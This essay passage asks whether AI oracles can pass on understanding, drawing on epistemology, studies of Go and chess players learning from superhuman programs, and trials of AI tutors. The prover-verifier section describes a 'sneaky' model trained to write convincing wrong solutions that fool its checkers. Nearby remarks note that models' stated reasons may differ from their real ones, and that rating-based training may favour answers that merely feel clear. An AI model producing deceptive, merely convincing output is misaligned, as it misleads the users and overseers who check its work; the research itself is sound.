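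This reply works if grasp is a precondition or a result of understanding. It fails if understanding *consists* in the abilities that Hills lists and abilities can't be passed on. Hazlett therefore argues that the abilities result from understanding, so people can explain climate change because they understand it. He adds that telling sometimes gives people an ability at once. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to test a steak by comparing it with the muscle at the base of the thumb. When the thumb touches the index finger, the muscle feels like rare meat, and with each further finger it feels like meat that has cooked for longer. A cook who is told this can use the test on the first try.

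Hills would reject Hazlett's ordering, but on either view Karl hasn't properly understood the tides until he can handle a question like the one about the sun. In the more instructive steak example, the trick works at once because everybody can already press things and compare how firm they feel. Grimm concludes from all his examples that whether telling works depends on whether the hearer is ready for it, and that this is as true of knowledge as of understanding.

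He is right that both need a prepared hearer, but they still differ. Burnyeat's schoolboy can have every concept in the proof, believe every line, believe that the lines prove the theorem, and still not see why the theorem is true. But someone who understands the sentence "the battle was in 1815" and believes it on good authority has nothing left to do. Tanigawa defends pessimism along these lines, although he accepts that people transmit understanding in a loose sense. Pessimism seems true if it means that no explanation guarantees understanding, even when the hearer takes in and accepts every sentence, but false if it means that explanations only ever prepare the hearer to understand.

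### Transmitting understanding and generating it

Part of the disagreement is about the word "transmit". Grimm compares handing someone a corkscrew with handing them a fistful of its parts. It would be a stretch to say that the second person has received a corkscrew. If transmission has to be like handing over the assembled corkscrew, understanding can't be transmitted, but Grimm thinks that knowledge can't be either, because the hearer always has to interpret what the speaker meant.

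Malfatti distinguishes two conceptions of transmission, which Tanigawa summarises. On the strict conception, the hearer must depend entirely on the speaker, who gets all the credit, so very little knowledge would count as transmitted. On the liberal conception, the speaker's testimony must play a "robust and salient causal role", but the two can share the credit, so nothing prevents a teacher from transmitting understanding.

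John Greco's account of knowledge is closer to the liberal conception. He treats transmission as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer, like a pass between two footballers. In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, he points out that only some testimony transmits knowledge in this way. A detective who catches out a lying witness learns from what the witness says, but the two are hardly cooperating. Elsewhere Greco asks why testimony, especially the extended testimony of a classroom, couldn't transmit understanding if understanding is a kind of knowledge. Karl's exchange about the sun fits the comparison with a pass quite well, because it needed both the questions and his attempts to answer them. It is less clear that an AI system can be a partner in a joint action. If it can't, we could say that Karl learned from something like a very responsive textbook, and he would understand the tides just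 as well.

This raises the question of whether the speaker has to understand anything. A speaker *transmits* understanding by passing on what they already have, and *generates* it by producing it in a hearer when they have none themselves. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that speakers can generate understanding, using the example of a science teacher called Lilith.

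In Malfatti's example, a teacher named Lilith thinks that recent warming is natural. When the principal asks her to teach a seminar on climate change, she reads the right reports, masters the theory that humans are causing it, and teaches it well, without mentioning that she doesn't believe it. She can draw out the theory's consequences and answer her pupils' questions. Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she rejects the theory that explains it. Her pupils understand the theory and, because they trust her, also believe it, so they gain an understanding of climate change that she lacks.

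Lilith's case does not show that an oracle can explain things without understanding anything, because Lilith understands the theory, and Malfatti makes this a condition of her success. Critics of a similar example about knowledge, in which a creationist teaches evolution, say it is enough for someone further back in the chain to have the knowledge. Climate scientists have it in the case of Lilith's pupils, but if an oracle discovered a new explanation, there might be no such person.

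But it isn't obvious why the source of an explanation would have to understand the subject. Tanigawa mentions a detective who comes to understand a crime from several witnesses, none of whom understands it. Boyd notes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that hearers learn from a speaker's words, not the speaker's state of mind, and he sees no reason why understanding should be different. If the oracle's output describes the real causes and Karl can follow it, he can understand the tides whatever is going on inside the machine. The machine's inner states matter mainly as evidence of whether its next explanation will be good.

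### False explanations that people can follow

Karl's explanation of the tides is not really true. Two bulges in line with the moon would form on a planet with a very deep ocean and no land. On Earth, continents block the bulges, and the sea is too shallow for them to keep up with the moon. The tide travels around each ocean basin as a long wave. High water at a port can come hours after the moon has passed overhead, and some coasts have only one high tide a day. An accurate account of the tide at one harbour requires the equations of fluid motion, the shape of the sea floor and a computer.

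The true reasons for a powerful oracle's answers might often be too complicated for anyone to follow. People might then be able to use only a simplified explanation, so it matters whether such an explanation can give them understanding even if it is false.

Catherine Elgin thinks a partly false explanation can still give understanding, as long as it is true enough for the purpose. According to Malfatti, Elgin thinks the false assumptions behind the ideal gas law help people see how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. The two-bulge model of the tides does something similar. It ignores coastlines and draws attention to the Moon's uneven pull, which gives most coasts two high tides a day.

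Henk de Regt also denies that understanding requires true theories. He emphasises that scientists must be able to use a theory, which depends on their skills and when they live. He and Victor Gijsbers would require a theory to be effective rather than true, meaning that people who use it reliably get things like correct predictions and practical applications. In their story, retold by Malfatti, an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of curved space-time. Newton believes the angel but lacks the mathematics to use the idea, so he understands gravity no better than before. His own theory, which is false if the angel is right, let him explain the tides.

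The story shows that truth isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that truth is unnecessary. *Factivists*, who think that false beliefs can't give anyone real understanding, can say Karl has grasped that the moon's pull varies across the Earth and that this drives the sea to rise and fall twice a day. The bulges just help him picture it. They can also ask why, if truth doesn't matter, astrology doesn't help us understand people's characters. De Regt can answer that astrology doesn't work. But Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets move on circles upon circles around the Earth, predicted their positions fairly well for centuries. Someone who had mastered it could say when Mars would next appear to move backwards, but would be wrong about why.

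The most plausible view is somewhere between Elgin's and the factivists'. A simplification gives a person understanding of a question if it correctly represents the dependencies that matter to that question. Karl's picture helps him understand why there are usually two tides a day rather than one, but it will mislead him if he uses it to explain why high water reaches a particular harbour at three o'clock.

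Hubert and Malfatti argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that understanding a phenomenon as well as anyone could requires intelligibility, sufficient truth, representational accuracy, reasonable endorsement and fit. When we cannot grasp the true reasons, these requirements conflict, and we have to settle for a less than ideal understanding.

An oracle's simplifications are also harder to check. Oceanographers can compare the two bulges with the full account and tell everyone else where the picture goes wrong. If only the oracle has the full account, people have to take its word for how far to rely on the picture. *Trust and the epistemic goods* describes trusting someone for the sake of understanding as being willing to put on a new pair of glasses and see what the world looks like through them. This fits what Karl does with the bulges, but he also needs a way to find out whether the glasses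 distort. He could use the simplified account to predict new cases and check the predictions against the world. This would catch many bad simplifications, but not one that, like Ptolemy's astronomy, made good predictions from a false picture.

### When an oracle's explanation could restore understanding

An oracle can restore someone's understanding of a question only if some account of it is simple enough for that person to grasp and accurate enough about what depends on what. Such an account may not exist. If the only proofs of a theorem are the kind that an opaque oracle prints, better teaching won't help. But people might give up too early, since the lack of a good explanation today doesn't show that none exists.

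The person needs enough background knowledge to make sense of the explanation. An oracle could supply this too by starting with more basic material, although that may take months of lessons instead of one reply. It would help if the oracle could identify the person's particular mistakes, as it did with its question to Karl about the sun. Boyd's cooperative testimony about morality similarly relies on the hearer's existing beliefs.

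The oracle's reasons also have to be reliable, as well as its answers. A system could predict every tide correctly and give a plausible but false explanation of them. Its record would give users good grounds for trusting the predictions, but it wouldn't show that the explanation was right. People can check the reasons themselves in mathematics, if they can follow them. For the sea or the climate, they would need independent evidence about at least some of the causes, and a warning wherever a simplification stops working.

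Finally, the person has to use the explanation, and trials have tested how often people do. Karl found his mistake because he guessed before he knew the answer. If he had asked the oracle for the answer about the sun as well, he would have learned one more fact about tides but kept his wrong idea of how they work. He could check his progress by switching the system off and asking himself why a small lake has almost no tide. He knows enough to work out that the moon pulls almost equally hard on both ends of the lake.

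## What people have learned from stronger systems since AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had something close to an AI oracle for ten years, and it has mostly given them answers without reasons. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The following year, a stronger version won 3–0 against Ke Jie, then ranked first. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has ever been rated above 3,900, and that the next version, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, the best human would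 win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Tournament games are a good source of evidence about what players have learned from these programs, because players aren't allowed to consult the programs during a game. But a game record contains only the moves, not the players' reasons for choosing them.

The ban on outside help matters because a player who uses a program can appear to have learned a great deal. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used one in an online match. By a program's estimate, her first 50 moves in that game each lowered her chance of winning by about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.35 points in her other 51 games.

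### Better moves, and when they came

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. To judge a move, they had a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. If the program's move would have given Black a 54% chance and Black's actual move gave 51%, the decision lowered Black's chance by three percentage points. A smaller reduction meant a better decision. They also looked for novel moves, meaning ones that nobody had been observed to play before.

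Professional Go players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played novel moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves, with the largest gains early in the game and among young players. *Computers and chess masters* reports the gain in that study's data as a little over half a percentage point within a year and two points in less than two years.

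The timing of the improvement hints at its cause. The public could see AlphaGo's games but couldn't use the program. The open-source program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, and similar programs and study tools followed. Players could now enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each possible move, and follow the line of play the program expected.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. The quality of their moves hardly changed while they had only AlphaGo's games to study, but it improved markedly once they had AI tools. Players who couldn't use the tools because they were doing military service didn't improve.

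Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that the professionals learned only when they could see the program's reasoning. But Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) say in *The dual edges of AI* that the same sort of tool can't explain why one pattern is better than another.

Both descriptions are partly right. The tools give answers but no reasons. But a player who can ask about any position can move one stone and see whether the estimate changes, to learn what a good move depends on. That is close to what Grimm means by understanding. Players couldn't test their own questions this way with AlphaGo's published games. The tools therefore fall somewhere between an oracle that only gives answers and one that also explains them, and the player has to work out the explanation.

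The comparison is imperfect. The professionals had 19 months with only AlphaGo's games, then 29 months with the tools, and some of the later gain may come simply from having answers about far more positions. The comparison with the soldiers makes it less likely that everyone was improving anyway, but the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

People can also learn from a machine by practising against it, which is different from getting answers from it. *Training with AI* (2023) found that early chess computers helped people improve by standing in for human training partners, who were scarce.

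### Memorised openings or a better grasp of the game

A professional could play better moves without understanding anything new. The same opening positions recur across games, so a player could memorise a program's top moves at home and then play them. Several findings suggest that players did a good deal of this. In the Korean data, Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement in the first 50 moves but none in moves 51 to 140, when games have less and less in common.

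Choi and colleagues studied standard corner patterns, which they define as the first eight moves in a corner. Players had developed hundreds of these over the game's history. In nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, the four most popular patterns made up about 8–13% of those played before strong programs became public in 2017, and up to 37% afterwards. Professionals had almost never used the pattern that became the most popular, but it soon accounted for 18.7%. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where they couldn't prepare.

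The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by players in the top tenth, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because stronger players can work out what the program's suggestions mean and how to continue from them. That's plausible, but the strongest players might also just study harder. Adopting more of the program's patterns didn't necessarily mean benefiting more, since the team's study of move quality found that less skilled players gained more.

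A player can memorise a move that never appeared in earlier games, because they may have learned it from a program the night before. Novel moves therefore show that professionals abandoned old habits, but not that they knew why the new moves worked.

The later part of the game is more informative. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how entangled positions were in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers had KataGo, an open-source program, predict who would own each point at the end of the game. Then they added a stone at a random empty point, measured how the predictions changed for each group of stones and each disputed area, and repeated this many times.

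The researchers linked a group to another group or area when the predictions for the two tended to change together, and they made the link stronger if the two were close to each other. They summarized the network in one number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which they call *strategic tension*. When tension is high, a player can't settle one fight without affecting several others.

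Since 2016, professionals have played the first 200 moves with more tension than professionals did in 2000–2015, which makes their play more like that of the programs. No one can memorise 200 moves against an opponent who chooses freely, so this change must involve more than openings.

But it doesn't follow that the players understand more. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were much weaker. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of Go programs was appearing around then, but they can't show that professionals learned this style from those programs. Tension isn't a measure of skill either. It is highest in beginners' games, because beginners get into crowded fights and lose many stones. A memorised opening might also lead to a complicated position that the player then has to handle as best he can. Human errors still increase through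 the late middle game, while the programs' errors seem to stay low.

The same result makes the Korean findings harder to interpret. If middle games have become more complicated, a professional who loses no more per move than before may have improved after all.

The Go records show that professionals learned many better answers and can use them without help. They probably grasp some things about Go that their predecessors didn't, but none of these studies included players' explanations of moves or tests on new positions that required one particular idea.

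### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried the second kind of test in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), having reported the main result in a 2023 preprint. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers wanted to find ideas in the program that human players lacked, teach them to champions, and see whether the champions could use them.

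AlphaZero's neural network converts each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers used two of these lists, one of which has 16,384 numbers. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search, which looks ahead along many possible lines of play and chooses one. They looked for weights that gave higher scores to positions along the chosen line than to those along inferior lines, or lower scores if the point of the plan was to avoid something. Many sets of weights could meet this condition, so they took the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of the weights zero and leaves out irrelevant information. They also started from positions where two versions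 of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move, so that they would tend to find ideas the program had learned late in its training.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fitted the same concept and used some of them to train a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the finished program's preferred move in fewer than 20% of these positions. A concept was teachable if the student then improved on positions it hadn't trained on. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
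- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a human may still have thought of it before.

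The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines of play. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

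| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, but 7 of 15 is about 9 points more than 6 of 16.) The four together solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

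One of the puzzles shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn. In the main line, the bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

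That explanation is short enough for any club player to follow, but the program gave only the moves. The researchers worked out what the moves were for.

The results are encouraging, but the study had only four participants, and the fourth improved by a single puzzle. It also had no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The second set may have been easier, although the researchers assigned the puzzles to the two sets at random. The champions may also have improved because the first round taught them to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious.

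A good control would have been a second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The researchers made this comparison with the student program, which learned much more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. They didn't repeat it with people, and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

If the improvement was real, the champions could reach the right conclusion in a similar case, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list and one that Karl lacked when he tried to go from squares to cubes. It is less clear that they could have said what the cases had in common. The researchers themselves admit that the link between their two examples of one concept isn't obvious, though each example makes sense by itself. A champion might be able to use an idea without being able to state it, which is the reverse of Karl's position with his memorised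 caption. Hills would probably say that such a champion only partly understands.

The four players are also among the best alive, and they could find a pattern in a handful of examples because they already knew so much about chess. Schut and colleagues suspect that other people would need to be taught differently. Most people would presumably need the reasons explained in words, and trials with students and office workers have tested how much such explanations help.

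### Training a system to write solutions that people can check

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can put their reasons into words, but their written solutions may become less clear if developers reward them only for correct final answers, because nothing in the training favours clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this in school-level mathematics by making a strong model write for a weaker one.

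The method has three roles. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Training rewards a larger model, the "helpful" prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Training goes in rounds, so the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's solutions and gets better at rejecting incorrect ones. The helpful prover can't rely on steps that the verifier is too weak to follow, so it has to write solutions that a limited reader can check.

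The researchers then gave solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though training had used only a small model as the reader. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same training therefore also produced a model that wrote increasingly convincing mistakes, and a reader who sees only a clear solution may not know which kind of model wrote it.

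The helpful prover, trained to be clear as well as correct, solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. For an AI oracle, this would mean choosing between a system that is right more often and one whose answers people can check. A developer might avoid the choice by having one system find the answer and another explain it, though the second system might then be explaining something it could not have found.

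People can check a solution without understanding it, as Burnyeat's schoolboy shows. The people in this study judged whether solutions were correct, but nobody tested whether they could solve a similar problem afterwards. Still, people are more likely to understand a solution they can check in a few minutes than one they can't read at all.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that models can now explain their moves in English, and suggests that this might help people learn from them faster. A Go player with such a model wouldn't have to work out every reason from estimates and lines of play. But that work may be part of how the professionals learned. Cerioli and colleagues also warn that learners may simply copy an AI's output unless somebody designs the teaching carefully.

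The reasons a system states may not be the ones that produced its answer. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict what the system will do next, but less to someone who only wants to understand the subject, as long as the stated reasons are true. For example, the explanation of the bishop move implies that White's plan fails if Black's pawn stays on its starting square, which anyone can check by putting the pawn back in a chess program.

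## Trials of learning with AI answers and explanations, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the four grandmasters, most people who ask an AI system a question know little about the subject, and they usually get an explanation in words along with the answer. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised trials with such people, including school pupils, undergraduates and programmers learning something new. The systems in these trials made mistakes, so they weren't oracles, but they were usually better at the exercises than the people using them.

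### How to test what someone has grasped

If Karl is allowed to use an AI oracle in an exam, he will get full marks whether he understands everything or copies every answer, so his marks don't measure his understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the related point that AI companies' usage records show people using existing skills, but reveal much less about whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

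An unaided transfer test can show more, but only if the new problems differ enough from the old ones. If Karl has practised working out 15% discounts, he only has to repeat the procedure to work out a 20% discount. Ruth, however, had to know why her procedure worked before she could go from squares to cubes.

The best-known trials of AI systems tested people soon after they had finished learning, but people who cram for an exam can do well the next morning and remember little a month later. A *delayed test*, given days or weeks after the lesson, would detect this forgetting.

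Researchers can also ask people to explain the subject in their own words. The answers take a long time to mark, but they reveal who can pick the right option from a list but couldn't have produced it themselves. Researchers can also compare people's scores with how well they think they understand. This shows whether people notice when they don't understand, which matters because those who notice can ask another question, but it doesn't measure understanding itself.

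### Copying solutions and working from hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils were reviewing mathematics their teachers had already covered. In the first part of each session, they solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had no AI. In the second part, all the pupils sat an exam without any help.

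During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

Bastani and colleagues report that pupils often asked GPT Base for a solution and copied it, while pupils with GPT Tutor were more likely to ask for help or try an answer themselves. Besides telling GPT Tutor to give hints, its instructions included correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had to solve each problem itself and often got it wrong. Some of the harm may therefore come from wrong answers, which an oracle wouldn't give. But pupils would have even more reason to copy from a system that was always right.

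GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable extra learning. Pupils who used it did more than twice as well in practice as those with only a textbook, but no better on the exam.

Hints did better in a 2024 trial, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, which had 274 participants and covered four areas of mathematics. People who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's hints and those of human tutors was not statistically significant. One likely reason for the contrast with Turkey is that the Turkish pupils without AI still had their notes and textbook, and a decent written explanation may be hard to improve on.

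### A physics tutor that asked students to try first

The strongest result in favour of AI teaching comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a class in which students work on problems and an instructor gives feedback. Students usually learn more in such classes than in ordinary lectures, so this is a demanding comparison. The study had 194 students in two groups. In the first week, one group learned about surface tension from the tutor at home while the other learned about it in class. In the second week, when the topic was fluid flow, the groups swapped.

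The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 for students who used the tutor and 3.5 for those in class, so the tutor group gained more than twice as much. After adjusting for earlier grades and other differences, the researchers estimated the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the tutor did better than about 74% of the students in class. The true advantage may be larger, because many students scored close to full marks and had little room to improve. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class.

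The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), states the main claim more cautiously. Its abstract reports that students learned "significantly more", whereas the abstract of the 2024 preprint reported "more than twice as much". The preprint also includes only 142 test results after the AI lesson, compared with 174 after the class. If the students who dropped out were those who got stuck, the tutor would look better than it was, although the adjustment for earlier grades should remove some of this effect. The test covered the lesson students had just finished, so it measured whether they had learned the material more than whether they could apply it in new situations.

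Differences in both the tools and the students may explain why these students learned so much when the pupils with GPT Base learned less than usual. GPT Base would have explained anything to a pupil who asked, but the Harvard system took students through each problem one part at a time and, KQED reports, encouraged them to try it before revealing the answer. The Harvard system also worked from correct solutions that the researchers had written out in full. Harvard students may also be more willing than most teenagers to struggle with a problem that a chatbot could finish for them.

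### One assistant and six ways of using it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what happens when adults choose how to use an ordinary assistant, rather than one a teacher has set up for them. Both were working at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so their company would not have hoped for this result.

The participants were 52 people who programmed regularly in Python and had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at the same time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce complete and correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to explain what pieces of code did, find errors and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

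People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, out of a possible 27. (The paper calls this 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) This deficit was 0.74 standard deviations, slightly larger than the physics tutor's advantage. They also weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The biggest gap was in finding errors. People without AI had made more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Karl found his mistake about the tides in much the same way.

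Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
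| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it again and again to check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The top and fourth rows are the most interesting pair. Both groups let the assistant write the code, and their screens would have looked nearly the same until one group started asking questions. The difference of 47 percentage points is large, but one group had two people and the other had four. Nobody assigned them to these habits at random, so it could be that better programmers are more curious about code they didn't write.

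Weighted by the number of people, the six scores in the table average about 51%, so the people without AI must have averaged roughly two-thirds. People who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the group without AI. They avoided the drop in scores that came with using the assistant, but there is no sign that its explanations taught them more than working alone would have. Only the two people in the top row clearly did better than the group without AI.

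Asking for an explanation wasn't enough by itself. Of the 25 people whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one, but some of them then let the assistant do the second task and scored poorly, largely because they hadn't mastered any of that task's concepts.

### Search results and ready-made summaries

Most people who look something up, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, aren't trying to pass a test on it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments on this kind of learning, with 10,462 participants. They learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or an ordinary web search, then wrote advice for somebody else.

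One way to test what people have learned is to have them write advice in their own words. In one experiment, according to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators rated such advice without knowing how each writer had learned about the topic. They found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun think people gain deeper knowledge by finding and combining information themselves, which a summary does for them. The effect appeared even when both groups saw the same core facts, so extra information on the web pages can't fully explain it. In terms of Grimm's corkscrew, the people who were given the loose parts seem to have understood better how they fit together.

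Another possible explanation is that a person who has read one tidy summary might put less effort into writing the advice. The participants were paid volunteers whose reward didn't depend on the quality of what they wrote, and PsyPost notes that people with a stake in the outcome might behave differently. For example, a gardener who could lose her own tomatoes would probably ask the chatbot a second question. A transfer test, such as asking what to do if the seedlings turn yellow, would help to separate shallow knowledge from low effort.

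### Reviews that find benefits

The evidence as a whole is more positive than the results from Turkey and Trio suggest. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the use of language models in education, describes four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies. In all four, using these models was associated with moderate to large improvements in achievement and knowledge, and moderate improvements in reasoning.

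If students in some of the studies behind these meta-analyses did the final task with the chatbot open, the average improvement partly reflects the chatbot's help rather than what students learned. Measures of motivation and engagement can't replace a test either. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. At Harvard, by contrast, both engagement and scores rose.

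*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reviews randomised trials with students of medicine, nursing and similar subjects. It pools 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants, and finds an average gain in theoretical knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations (plausible range 0.13 to 0.94). Results vary so much between trials that a new one could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

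A spread that wide suggests there is no general answer to whether AI helps people learn. The Trio experiment fits this, as the same assistant was associated with scores of 24% and 86%. Results from newer work are still mixed. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, that has not yet been peer reviewed. One of the paper's researchers worries that students are letting AI do their thinking in writing and science as well as mathematics.

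### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people are poor judges of what they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday things such as zips and flush toilets work. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many had discovered they couldn't explain much. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films.

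They suggested that people confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone holding a zip can watch the teeth come together, and this makes her feel that she knows how it works.

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found something similar with the internet in 2015. Some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Afterwards, everyone rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as the weather. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. They seem to have mistaken having access to explanations for knowing them, and an AI oracle would give people access to explanations of nearly everything.

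The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) why a mistaken feeling of understanding is harmful. People can't think about every question forever, so they need a signal for when to stop, and a feeling of clarity is a natural one. Anyone who can produce this feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop thinking too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything, and the neat numerical scores that bureaucracies use.

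This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company trains its system on users' ratings, and users rate answers highly when they make things feel clear, the training will favour those answers whether or not people can use them afterwards.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied these ideas to scientists in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024). They warn that researchers may think they understand a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it. This closely matches the illusion of explanatory depth, with a model in place of the zip. Researchers may also believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are only exploring the ones that suit their AI tools, or believe that the tools have no point of view. Messeri and Crockett base these warnings on earlier research, not on an experiment with scientists.

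The trials had mixed results on whether people who learn from chatbots overestimate what they have learned. The Turkish pupils who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned any less. The programmers who used the assistant correctly reported learning less than the other group. Çelebi (2025), in *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources*, reports that Melumad and Yun's participants also felt they had learned less from ChatGPT than from Google.

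The programmers answered the question about learning after taking the quiz, which would have exposed any illusion of understanding they started with, as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Ordinary users of an oracle rarely have to take a quiz. Feeling that one has learned less doesn't necessarily help either, since someone may know that she only skimmed the summary and still not go back to it.

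### Visible reasoning and deference

Many AI systems now write out intermediate steps, which developers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and users can often read these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text is more likely to make people defer to an answer than understand it, even though it can look like just what they need to understand it. Their claim is about what probably happens, and they support it with other people's experiments rather than data of their own.

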